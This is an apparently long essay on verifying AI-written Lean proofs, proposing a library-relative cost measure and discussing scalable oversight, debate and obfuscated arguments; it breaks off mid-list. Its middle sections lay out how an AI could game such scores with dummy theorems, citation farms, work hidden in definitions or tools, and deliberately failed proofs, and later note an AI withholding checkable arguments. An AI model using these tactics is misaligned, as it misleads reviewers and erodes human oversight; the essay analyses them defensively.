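A formal proof can establish the right theorem without confirming the written proof that accompanies it. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is an example. According to CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of OpenAI's description of the code, the main theorems are that for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting conditions and forces have no smooth solution that lasts for all time. In unbounded space, the theorem rules out only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that the work consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and that as of September no human being had read it all.

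Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest results in Lean need m + 5, because they use a different series to bound the answer. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean version needs a second quantity and uses a different argument.

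Both differences are in intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it doesn't guarantee that the paper's version of these steps is right. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

They use a much simpler case to explain how such differences arise. They asked an AI model for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². An AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it has an incentive to repair or replace the original argument.

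A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to check only the formal statement. One who wants to understand why it is true will probably turn to the 166 pages, and the kernel's verification of the Lean version does not make those pages easier to check.

### The regress argument

A program that could check what a statement means would save a great deal of expert time. Kallel and El Louadi argue that this is impossible in principle, building on James Fetzer's 1988 distinction between a formal object and what it represents. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, also count specification and regress among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust theorems through a social process of reading, criticising and using them.

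Kallel and El Louadi's argument has these steps:

1. A mechanical check can compare only formal objects.
2. The question people asked is not a formal object, because its meaning depends on how people in the field use its terms.
3. To check mechanically that a formal statement S matches the question, someone must therefore write the question as another formal statement, S′.
4. A match between S and S′ shows that S is faithful only if S′ is faithful.
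5. A mechanical check of S′ would need yet another formal statement, and so on.

The chain can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people asked.

The argument shows that fidelity can't be proved mechanically, but not that the final judgement must take much effort. S′ can be much easier to judge than S, or experts may have judged it already. For the Riemann hypothesis, S′ was Mathlib's own statement, so tools only had to confirm that Alpöge's version was identical. A shared library reduces the cost of an expert check, at least for questions that people can state with its definitions, although Kallel and El Louadi write that nothing drives that cost toward zero.

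A check can also provide evidence without being a proof. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each formal statement with its source and asks for a new draft until it approves one. The system locks the statement and starts looking for a proof only after that approval. This should catch some mistakes, but people still need to find out how often the model's reviews are wrong. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta used AI systems to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and mostly relied on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy examined the formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

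Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical sentence, whether the things it refers to exist. A perfect general translator is therefore impossible. A person or a program may still be able to check one particular sentence, which is usually all a reader needs.

### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to prove that a local definition is equivalent to the library's. In the example at the start, an author who tried to prove that `MyEven n` holds exactly when `Even n` does, for every n, would fail at n = 1. If the definition had been correct, the proof would have let readers rely on `Even` and ignore the local version. This remedy works only if the library has a matching concept and readers know the library's conventions. Even vetted definitions can mislead. For example, Mathlib's `finrank` gives 0 for an infinite-dimensional space.

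When the library has no matching concept, authors can test a definition on known cases. Trying to prove that 15 doesn't satisfy `MyEven` would expose the mistake, while a proof that 14 satisfies it would not. For property (T), an author could prove that the group of 3-by-3 integer matrices with determinant 1 has it and that the group of integers doesn't. The first is a substantial theorem, so good tests can take a lot of work to write, although they are easy to read. Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought of.

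Independent formalisations help if different people or systems are unlikely to make the same mistake. There are at least two Lean versions of the unit distance counterexample, one by Logical Intelligence and one by plby, in *Erdos90*. A proof that their final theorems are equivalent would be worthless, because once both theorems are proved, Lean can show in one line that each implies the other, even if they are about unrelated things. It would be useful to compare the definitions instead, for example by proving that both versions count the same number of unit distances in every finite set of points. Even then, two AI systems trained on similar texts could share a misunderstanding.

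### A library-relative statement cost

These remedies suggest a way to measure the cost of checking a statement S for a reader with a frozen library L. The measure should count every definition outside L that S uses, directly or through other definitions, and count each one once. These definitions are the part of S's dependency closure that lies outside L. The measure should ignore definitions that appear only in the proof, because a mistake in them can't change what S means.

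Definitions further from the library should cost more. A reader can compare a definition that uses only library terms with its intended meaning directly. To check one that rests on three layers of new definitions, the reader has to understand and remember all three. Let the depth of an item be 1 if it uses only L, and otherwise one more than the greatest depth among the new definitions it uses. Then

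statement cost of S given L = depth(S) + (sum of the depths of the new definitions S depends on).

The statement that 7 + 7 is even has a cost of 1 with Mathlib's `Even`. With `MyEven`, the cost is 3, because the definition adds 1 and the statement itself has depth 2. If an author proves that a new definition is equivalent to a library one, the reader can treat the new definition as part of L after reading the statement of that equivalence, which has a cost of 1.

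In a more layered example from Bastounis and colleagues, an author defines a polynomial p, then the property that p = 0 has no solution for a given n, then the smallest n with that property, then the number r = 1/(n + 1). The theorem is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The definitions have depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the theorem has depth 5, so the cost is the sum, 15, although the equation looks trivial.

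For the ten OpenAI results, Kallel and El Louadi counted definitions without weighting them by depth, which they list as a limitation. A theorem in the Connes file that used all 22 definitions would have a cost ranging from 24, if each definition used only Mathlib, to 276, if each built on the one before. The count is 22 in both cases, but a program could calculate the depths from the code.

The weights are a guess at human effort, and nobody has tested them. They also treat concepts as equally difficult if they are at the same depth, so a definition of property (T) counts as no harder than a definition of an even number. An explanation cost would include the time needed to learn property (T).

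The measure can also penalise good organisation. A chain of three definitions followed by a theorem scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, but writing everything out in one long statement lowers the score to 1. Multiplying each item's depth by its length narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If each of the four items has 10 symbols, the chain scores 100 and the long statement about 40, even though the long statement may well be harder to read. A score based on definitions therefore needs protection against authors who rearrange or hide difficulty to lower it.

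Even a correct cost would not show where a mistake is. In the example with r, the equation p = 0 has a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without one. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and proves a theorem about a number that the original author failed to define. The problem comes from the library's convention for empty sets, which the measure treats as safe.

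Leaving something out of a statement can make it easier to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more papers, about 42% of which initially had formal proofs. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the formalisations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers or only parts of them, although he had not confirmed this himself. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the example of a paper whose construction implies that a certain group is not sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. The Lean statement does not include this consequence.

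To find such gaps, a reader has to compare the formal statement with everything the paper claims. Authors can make this much easier. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its results to the Lean theorems that prove them, and lists the claims the code does not cover. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals also name the person who checked the formal statement, and that authors report which definitions are local.

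## How self-cited lemmas can lower a score without making an argument easier to check

Training an AI to produce arguments with a low library-relative cost rewards every change that lowers the score, including changes that don't help readers. Many of these changes involve self-cited lemmas, which the AI wrote and only its own work cites. How much they can lower a score depends on how the scoring rule counts them.

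Suppose an AI proves a theorem in 20 steps by citing a lemma, and the lemma's own proof takes 1,000 steps. Neither result is in the library, so a reader has to follow 1,020 steps.

### Lemmas that enter the library for free

The simplest rule adds every proved lemma to the library. Citing the lemma then adds almost nothing to the theorem's score, which drops from 1,020 to 20. The AI can lower the score further by stating the theorem itself as a lemma, putting all 1,020 steps into the lemma's proof, and citing the lemma. The theorem then scores 1, and the same method would give a score of 1 to any other theorem the AI can prove.

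A ban on exact copies doesn't help much. If the theorem is about every number above 10, the AI can prove a lemma about every number above 9 and derive the theorem from it in two steps. To rule this out, someone would need a list of all the statements that easily imply the theorem, like the one Nikolaou compiled by hand.

### Dummy theorems that share the cost

A reuse charge divides a lemma's size among the results that use it. Suppose a theorem scores 1,020, of which 1,000 comes from a lemma that no other result uses. The AI can lower this score by adding dummy theorems whose only purpose is to cite the lemma, such as one-step special cases for n = 1, n = 2 and so on. One dummy theorem halves the lemma's contribution, and 99 reduce it to 10, which lowers the theorem's score to 30.

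Most of the steps now count toward the dummies' scores instead of the original theorem's. Each dummy has a score of 1 + 10 = 11, so the scores of all 100 theorems add up to 30 + 99 × 11 = 1,119, the number of steps in the whole collection. The average score per theorem has fallen from 1,020 to about 11, but a reader who only wants to check the original theorem still has to follow 1,020 steps.

### Importance scores

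Another rule might admit only lemmas that are important to the rest of the library. Aksenov and colleagues propose a measure of importance based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They want to use it to direct AI agents toward interesting mathematics, but it could also help decide which lemmas belong in a library.

The measure imagines a walker who moves between items at random. From item u, the probability of moving to item v is

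P(v, u) = α × w(u, v)/W(u) + (1 − α) × J₀(v)/Z.

With probability α, the walker follows one of the references in its current item u. Otherwise it jumps to any item in the library, with a probability proportional to that item's value J₀. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Here w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of J₀ over all items in the library.

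J₀ is a weighted average of two ratios, after rescaling. The first is the item's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length. The second is the wrapped length of its proof divided by the wrapped length of its statement.

Suppose all items have the same J₀, and let b be the share of time each item gets from jumps alone. Since nothing cites a dummy theorem, its score is b. If it cites only the target lemma, it passes αb to that lemma. A lemma with k such dummies and no other users therefore has a score of b(1 + αk). Aksenov and colleagues don't fix α. With α = 0.85, a common choice for web pages, 99 dummies multiply the lemma's score by about 85. If only half of each dummy's references are to the lemma, the factor is about 43. If the dummies instead form a chain, in which each cites the next and the last cites the lemma, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7.

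Each dummy can also have a high J₀ itself, because a few tokens that refer to something deep in the library have an enormous unwrapped length. One seven-token item in Mathlib unwraps to 10^48 symbols. If each dummy had ten times the average J₀, 99 of them would multiply the score of a lemma with average J₀ by about 840. Aksenov and colleagues recognise that such abbreviations contribute little compression of their own. To find the names that matter most, they suggest filtering out items that few others refer to, but a lemma that 99 dummies refer to would pass that filter.

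Website owners have used the same trick on search engines by building link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to a target page. Some academic authors and journals have similarly traded citations. A link farm can be more effective than a set of dummy theorems because the target page can link back to the farm, so the walker keeps returning to the target. With α = 0.85, this multiplies the target's score by a further 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6. Lean doesn't allow circular proofs, so a lemma can't cite the dummies that cite it.

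### Limits on the size of each piece

Someone who worries about very long proofs might score an output by its largest piece. The AI could then split the 1,000-step lemma into a chain of 20 lemmas with 50 steps each. This lowers the score from 1,000 to about 52, but it raises the reader's total from 1,020 steps to 1,058, because each of the 19 additional lemmas adds one step for its name and one for its citation.

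Splitting a proof in the right places helps readers, but if the AI splits it at arbitrary points, each new lemma may have to restate everything the rest of the argument still needs. The largest piece is about the same size whether the splits are well placed or arbitrary.

Rewards for individual steps have a similar weakness. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several such rewards while training a prover with 7 billion parameters. One measures how much each command reduces the number of open goals (statements still to be proved). A command that leaves a of b goals open earns 1 − a/b, or 0 if the number has grown. Proving a single goal directly earns 1. Splitting it into ten goals earns 0, but proving those one at a time then earns 1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1, or about 2.9. If the training adds up these rewards, it favours unnecessary splitting.

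Ji and colleagues also tried a reward for proofs with fewer commands. Their printed formula adds a point for every command, so either it lacks a minus sign or the reward favoured longer proofs. None of these rewards made much difference to how many problems the model solved, which was 68.4% of a benchmark when they rewarded only success and between 67.2% and 69.2% when they added one of these rewards. These percentages don't show whether the proofs became easier to read.

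### Hiding work in automation or definitions

Aksenov and colleagues count a call to an automatic tool as one token, because counting every reference it generates would make some proofs look long for reasons unrelated to their mathematics. But a token count also lets an author put work where it adds little to the score. In Nikolaou's Lean proofs, the same argument can score very differently before and after Lean expands it.

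| Theorem | Proof | Source tokens | Size after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first n numbers | Induction, with an automatic algebra command | 32 | 862 |
| Sum of the first n numbers | Induction, with each rewrite justified | 72 | 201 |
| Irrationality of √2 | Parity, with automation | 164 | 12,836 |
| Irrationality of √2 | Parity, with more steps written out | 358 | 7,796 |
| Infinitely many primes | Euclid's argument | 211 | 287 |
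| Infinitely many primes | Citation of a result about the sum of 1/p | 50 | 7 |

For the first two theorems, the proof with fewer tokens is larger after expansion. Someone who trusts the algebra command may well find the 32-token proof easier to check. The score is misleading when the reader doesn't trust the tool, or when the AI uses a tool to try thousands of cases instead of giving an argument.

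The last proof in the table is short by both counts, but it depends on 16,247 items in Mathlib, compared with 5,435 for Euclid's argument. This doesn't matter to a reader who trusts Mathlib. The expanded size is only 7 because Nikolaou's program expands a proof's own lemmas but not Mathlib's. An AI able to add its own results to the library could therefore get the same low size without saving the reader any work.

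An AI can also move work into a definition, because Lean definitions can contain proofs:

```
def example_one : {n : ℕ // Rare n} := ⟨8128, long_argument⟩
theorem rare_exists : ∃ n, Rare n := ⟨example_one.1, example_one.2⟩
```

Here `Rare` is some property of numbers, and `long_argument` stands for a 1,000-step proof that 8,128 has it. The definition contains both the number and that proof, and the theorem only extracts them. A score that counts only the proofs of theorems would leave out the 1,000 steps.

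Worse, an AI could lower its score by changing what the theorem means. Suppose it takes 200 steps to prove that every "tame" number has property B. If the AI adds property B to its definition of "tame", the proof takes one step and the theorem becomes worthless. OpenAI's ten results use 218 local definitions that a proof-only score would not count, although nothing suggests that the AI wrote any of them to lower a score.

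### Rewarding savings instead of low cost

Realised compression is Aryal's measure of how much of the available shortening an author achieves. It is useful for comparing proofs whose authors weren't trying to score well on it, but rewarding it would encourage authors to create repetition and then remove it. The 247-step proof in the earlier example had a realised compression of about 56%.

Suppose the proof's author adds and names a pointless 50-step detour that the argument takes ten times. The proof now has 308 steps as written, 890 without inline claims, 306 with only the useful inline claims, and 230 with every repeated piece named. Realised compression rises to log₂(890/306) / log₂(890/230), or about 79%, although the reader now has 61 more steps to follow. A score based on total size would rise from 247 to 308 and correctly rank the new version as worse.

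### Filters in ImProver 2

Some designers of AI tools already take precautions against pointless lemmas. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a small language model to rewrite Lean proofs so that they use fewer commands, name fewer library lemmas or have higher modularity. Their modularity score counts the intermediate claims that a proof states and proves separately. A model could easily raise this number with useless claims, so a claim counts only if it passes four filters:

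1. It must not duplicate an earlier claim, even with different variable names or a different order of conditions.
2. It must not be a wrapper, which merely restates the goal it is supposed to help prove, for example with an extra "for all".
3. Its proof must have more than two steps, which excludes claims that a single automatic command can settle.
4. The main proof must use it, either directly or through other claims that count.

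The last filter starts from the main proof and works backward, so a group of claims that only support each other scores nothing. Applied to a whole library, this rule would remove the benefit of the 99 dummy theorems, because the main theorem doesn't use them.

The filters can still let through claims that add little. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate their measure with a proof that the modal logic KD5 is no stronger than KD45. The first claim is that this holds if every axiom of KD5 is an axiom of KD45, and its proof only applies a general library lemma. The second claim is that KD45 does include all of KD5's axioms. Both claims count, but a reader who knows the library lemma needs only the second.

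An AI could also pass all four filters by cutting a 90-step argument into 30 different claims, each proved in three steps and used to prove the next. This would add 30 to the modularity score and about 60 steps to the proof. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't exclude every questionable way of dividing a proof.

Their count of library lemmas has a different gap, because it includes only lemmas that the proof names. In one example, the model removed the names of three elementary facts about "and" and "there exists" and used automatic commands to find the necessary facts. The new version names fewer lemmas but may depend on just as many.

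Training raised the scores. When Ahuja and colleagues took the best of 16 attempts at each theorem, the trained model added an average of 0.143 claims that passed the filters, compared with 0.003 for the original model. They describe their measures as stand-ins for quality and did not ask Mathlib's maintainers to compare the results, so we don't know whether the additional claims help anyone.

### Lemmas that LEGO-Prover never reused

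An AI can also fill a library with single-use lemmas when no score rewards it for doing so. LEGO-Prover translates informal proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle. One part writes proofs while another writes and improves lemmas in a shared library for later proofs to use. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether later proofs used these lemmas.

They ran the system with three language models, on all or part of a set of competition problems. Across these runs it produced 273 successful proofs and offered the prover 843 different lemmas from its library. No lemma appeared word for word in more than one successful proof. One lemma's name appeared in a second proof, but in a faulty step that an automatic repair later replaced. The models did use some lemmas in a single proof. In the largest run, 47 of 189 successful proofs included the name of a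 lemma the system had offered.

The prover might also have used lemmas without copying them exactly. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. Lemmas that the system had given the prover resembled individual proofs more closely than lemmas it had not. But they were no more likely to resemble two different proofs, so they seem to have been too specific to help with other problems.

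LEGO-Prover had seemed to benefit from its library because, with the two stronger models, it solved more problems than a simpler system given the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used about 6 to 14 times as much computing power, and the advantage disappeared when both systems used the same total computing power. For example, on a fifth of the problems, LEGO-Prover's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 29.3% to 23.8%, compared with 23.1% for the simpler system.

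The language models in this study are now old, and newer ones may write more general lemmas. The study still shows that the size of an AI's library is poor evidence of reuse. A reuse charge would have treated these lemmas correctly, since a lemma with one user still counts in full toward the score.

### Gaming and by-products of training

LEGO-Prover had no reward for reuse, so its single-use lemmas were a by-product of how it worked. The same may be true of the single-use claims that Aryal, and Asher and Pellegrino, found in AI-written libraries, since an AI that tries to prove a theorem one piece at a time will naturally leave such claims behind. An AI would be gaming the score if it wrote lemmas because they improve it, whether out of a habit reinforced by training or because it knows the scoring rule and plans around it. No one seems to have reported an AI writing dummy theorems to lower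 a library-relative cost, but few systems have been scored on one.

Developers could look for gaming by training two copies of a model on the same problems and rewarding only one for a low score. If dummy theorems or wrappers appear only in the rewarded copy's work, the reward is the likely cause. Developers could also tell a model about a new scoring rule, without training it further, and see whether its lemmas change.

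Both kinds of clutter waste a reader's time, but they need different remedies. A tool that deletes unused claims can remove by-products and will probably keep working. But if training rewards an AI for its score after this deletion, it will favour whatever clutter the tool misses.

### A frozen library with full charging

The most direct defence is to freeze the library before the AI starts and count in full everything outside it that the theorem depends on. This gives a score of 1,020 in the original example.

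Adding 99 dummy theorems leaves the score at 1,020, because the theorem being scored doesn't depend on them. Restating the theorem as a lemma raises the score to 1,022, and splitting the long lemma into 20 pieces raises it to 1,058. A self-cited lemma can lower the score only if it shortens the rest of the argument by more than the lemma adds. Naming a piece that the argument uses once never does this, so the lemma has to remove repetition. The repetition doesn't have to be literal, since one general lemma can replace many similar arguments about different numbers.

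This protection works only if the score also counts new definitions and the output of any tool that readers don't trust. Otherwise the AI can lower its score by moving parts of its argument into them.

Counting a lemma's full proof in the score of every theorem that uses it can undervalue a lemma with many real uses. If ten theorems each take 20 steps of their own and share a 1,000-step lemma, their separate scores add up to 10,200, although a reader who checks all ten follows only 1,200 steps. Scoring the theorems together solves this, as long as the AI doesn't choose the batch and the score isn't an average. An AI that chose the batch could lower an average score by adding easy theorems.

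People also have to update the library at some point, or the score will keep counting concepts they learned long ago as new. They then have to decide which of the AI's lemmas to add, and the remaining defences mainly concern that decision.

### Counting only independent users

A library's maintainers could count only citations from work that the AI didn't write. The lemma with 99 dummies would then have no counted citations and wouldn't qualify for admission. In the PageRank-style score, the maintainers could let the walker jump only to items that people wrote or vetted. The walker would never reach a dummy, so the dummy would have no score to pass on. Search engines can resist link farms similarly, by starting from pages that people trust.

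It may be difficult to tell whether a lemma's users are independent. Two copies of the same model could cite each other's lemmas, and people who write Lean with an AI assistant may cite whatever it suggests. Even an excellent lemma starts with no independent users. Gangloff also compared later use with the theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and found that citation counts are weak evidence of value.

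### Testing lemmas on held-out proofs

Another option is to test whether a lemma shortens proofs that the AI hasn't seen. Suppose a lemma takes 1,000 steps to prove and shortens 40 out of 100 test proofs by 30 steps each. It saves 1,200 steps, which is more than its own proof takes. Dummy theorems don't affect this result because they aren't among the test proofs.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an experiment close to this. An AI agent started with three axioms of propositional logic and one rule of inference, with no human-written theorems to learn from. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and repeatedly added a selection of them to its own library.

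The selection has two stages. The agent first discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, it keeps "A implies A" and discards the version in which A is "B implies C". This would also remove dummy theorems that are special cases of a lemma. It then prefers theorems that it finds hard to prove again, which it estimates as

chance of success = (m + 1)/(n + 2),

where m is the number of successes in n attempts. A theorem with one success in 18 attempts has an estimate of 0.1, so it ranks ahead of one with 17 successes, whose estimate is 0.9. An AI that understood this rule could promote a lemma by failing to prove it on purpose.

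Ota and colleagues then gave the selected theorems to outside language models, which became better at finding proofs. This is good evidence that the theorems are useful beyond the agent's own work, although propositional logic is a very small part of mathematics. It doesn't show that the theorems help people check proofs. To test that, researchers would have to give the new lemmas to some readers but not others, and compare how long both groups take to check new proofs and how many errors they make. The test proofs would have to be kept secret from the AI, which could otherwise write lemmas that fit only those proofs.

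### Ignoring names and arrangement

A score should not change when an author renames variables or moves part of an argument into a lemma. Nikolaou, writing mainly about rewards for new kinds of proof, argues that a score that does change in these cases will reward renaming and unnecessary detours. If the score is sensitive to the level of detail, it will also reward splitting lemmas.

Invariance can be hard to achieve. Lean names some auxiliary lemmas after the theorem they belong to. Until Nikolaou standardised these names, some of his measures distinguished between copies of a proof that differed only in their variable names. In all three of his Lean examples, the original and rearranged proofs still differed after he expanded the lemmas, because Lean's commands had built them in different ways.

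A score also should not be completely unaffected by inlining, which means replacing each lemma with its proof. Inlining the lemma about safe jumps turns a proof of a few hundred steps into one of about 10^30 steps. A score that treated the two as equal would ignore the reason people use lemmas. One compromise is to inline only the lemmas that are used once, then score the result. This removes the effect of splitting a proof into a chain of lemmas, but it would also give no credit to single-use lemmas that divide a proof in helpful places.

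### Outside review

Maintainers can require that someone other than the author approve each lemma. A good reviewer can recognise a wrapper or a misleading definition that filters miss. But reviewing 1,000 lemmas at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

AI reviewers are cheaper but less consistent, as Caldwell found when he ran the same judge twice. Submitters can easily exploit this inconsistency by resubmitting. If a reviewer accepts a useless lemma 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Maintainers would need to limit resubmissions, including slightly altered versions of a lemma.

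### Several measures at once

Nikolaou recommends describing a proof with several measures, because manipulating all of them together is harder. The table applies this idea to the original example. In the last row, the AI replaces 900 steps of the lemma with one call to a tool that generates 3,000 steps.

| Version | Reuse charge | Largest piece | Steps as written | Full charge, including tool output |
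|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| With 99 dummy theorems | 30 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Lemma split into 20 pieces | 1,058 | 52 | 1,058 | 1,058 |
| Most of the lemma automated | 121 | 101 | 121 | 3,120 |

The third column counts only what the theorem depends on. A large disagreement between the columns is a sign that someone should look at the proof. But an AI can make all three changes at once and lower the first three scores together, so adding more measures with known weaknesses gives limited protection. The full charge doesn't fall in any row, but it greatly overstates the work for a reader who trusts the tool.

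## What the measures can do for scalable oversight

People who supervise AI systems could use library-relative cost to decide which arguments to rely on. The hoped-for rule is to accept an AI's argument x only if

C(x given L) ≤ B

and reviewers who check it find no fault. L is a frozen library, and B is the reviewers' budget. Reviewers who can check 50 steps an hour and have eight hours have a budget of 400 steps. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman expresses a similar hope: whenever people rely on an AI's answer, it should rest on something that a person fully understood.

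The rule depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers reliably judge arguments that are within their budget.
2. The score does not understate the cost of checking.
3. False claims do not have arguments that pass.
4. The true claims that matter have arguments within the budget.

If important true claims lack arguments that are easy to check, people lose useful results but don't accept anything false. The other failures are more dangerous because they can lead people to accept false claims.

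### Short arguments that reviewers misjudge

People can misjudge an argument even when it takes only a few minutes to read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, both before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. The test was hard because about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Groups that decided by weighted vote reached 65.3%.

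False arguments can also take very little effort to check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school word problems and rewarded them when another model, the judge, approved their solutions. The judge accepted one solution that correctly finds that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then adds these numbers to get 31 instead of 41. Any sensible cost measure would give this solution a very low score. A cost limit makes it possible for reviewers to find such a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

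The rule's protection also depends on what the AI submits. Suppose 80 out of 100 arguments within the budget are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. They accept 72 correct arguments and 4 faulty ones, so about 5% of what they accept is faulty. If the faulty arguments become convincing enough for reviewers to accept 60% of them, that share rises to 14%. This could happen without any change in the arguments' cost scores.

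### Errors in the score, and true claims without cheap arguments

Even with a frozen library and full charging, a step count may understate the hours reviewers need, so they could leave a margin for error. If checking might take twice as much work as the score indicates, a team with a budget of 400 steps should accept only arguments that score 200 or less. A wider margin protects better against underestimates but excludes more true claims.

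Some true claims have no argument that is easy to check. Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* discusses an example from Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every statement in this theory, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that infinitely many statements have no proof or refutation of practical length. These are worst cases, and it is unclear how often the statements people care about are like this.

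Dean and Naibo used such results to argue that major open questions would remain hard for AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since weakened that argument, although even the 76,000-line version is far too long for most reviewers to check.

People can also know something without having a step-by-step argument for it. A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines may be right to expect one to fail but unable to prove it to someone without that experience. AI models also learn from patterns in data, so some of what they learn may be of this kind. The acceptance rule would exclude such knowledge, so people would have to judge it another way, such as by recording how often the model's past predictions were right.

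### What a high score leaves open

If a valid argument takes 300 steps, someone with the library can check the claim in 300 steps. But finding a valid argument that takes 30,000 steps doesn't rule out a shorter one. For example, the first published disproof of the unit distance conjecture required class field theory, and Alpöge later answered OpenAI's original question in one page.

Proving that no short argument exists is much harder than finding one. No program can calculate the shortest description of every text. Finding the shortest formal proof is easier in principle, since a program can list every candidate up to a given length and check each one. But Mathlib has 254,173 declarations, so there are about 10^54 ways to write even a list of ten citations, which is too many to check.

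If a capable AI searches for a long time for an argument that is easy to check and fails to find one, this is some evidence that none exists. The strength of the evidence depends on the AI's effort, because an AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny could withhold such an argument. The acceptance rule removes the benefit of withholding it, since the rule excludes arguments that are hard to check, whatever the reason for the difficulty. But reviewers shouldn't take a high score as a sign that the claim is false.

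### Debate and obfuscated arguments

When checking a whole argument would exceed the reviewers' budget, they may be able to check a small part of it instead. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for choosing that part. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to how a piece of outside software behaves, then to which version of it the company runs. A person can settle that question quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

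*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits the judge has to read in ideal conditions. Suppose a circuit of s two-input logic gates computes the answer. Alice, the first debater, writes down the output of every gate. Bob, her opponent, gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads this number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 63 for a billion billion.

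This calculation assumes that Bob can always find the faulty gate. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had tested debate by having people debate physics problems, described how this assumption fails. A dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a fault but neither can find it.

For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But no known method would let him find the factors in a reasonable time. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably choose one that contains no factor, and lose.

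Whether a library-relative score would catch this depends on what it counts. Each step the judge sees may be easy to check, so a score for those steps alone would be low. Full charging would count every subclaim and put the argument over budget. But it would also put long honest arguments over budget, and debate is meant to make those usable.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes the entire argument as steps that people can judge. Bob points to one step he says is faulty, and the judge needs at most one human judgement to decide whether he is right. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the written argument takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

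The written argument may still be too long to produce. Suppose an AI, Alice, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could instead write out her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one that Bob challenges, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob can't tell which step is wrong, he may have to make her expand them all, and the obfuscation problem returns.

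The same post suggests a partial remedy in which Bob sets Alice related problems whose answers he already knows. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. If she can't, the judge has reason to doubt that she knows where the factors of x are. The post treats this as an open line of research because the method works in some cases and fails in others.

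### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task in their 2025 paper so that he no longer has to find the fault. Their protocol, prover–estimator debate, works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
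3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
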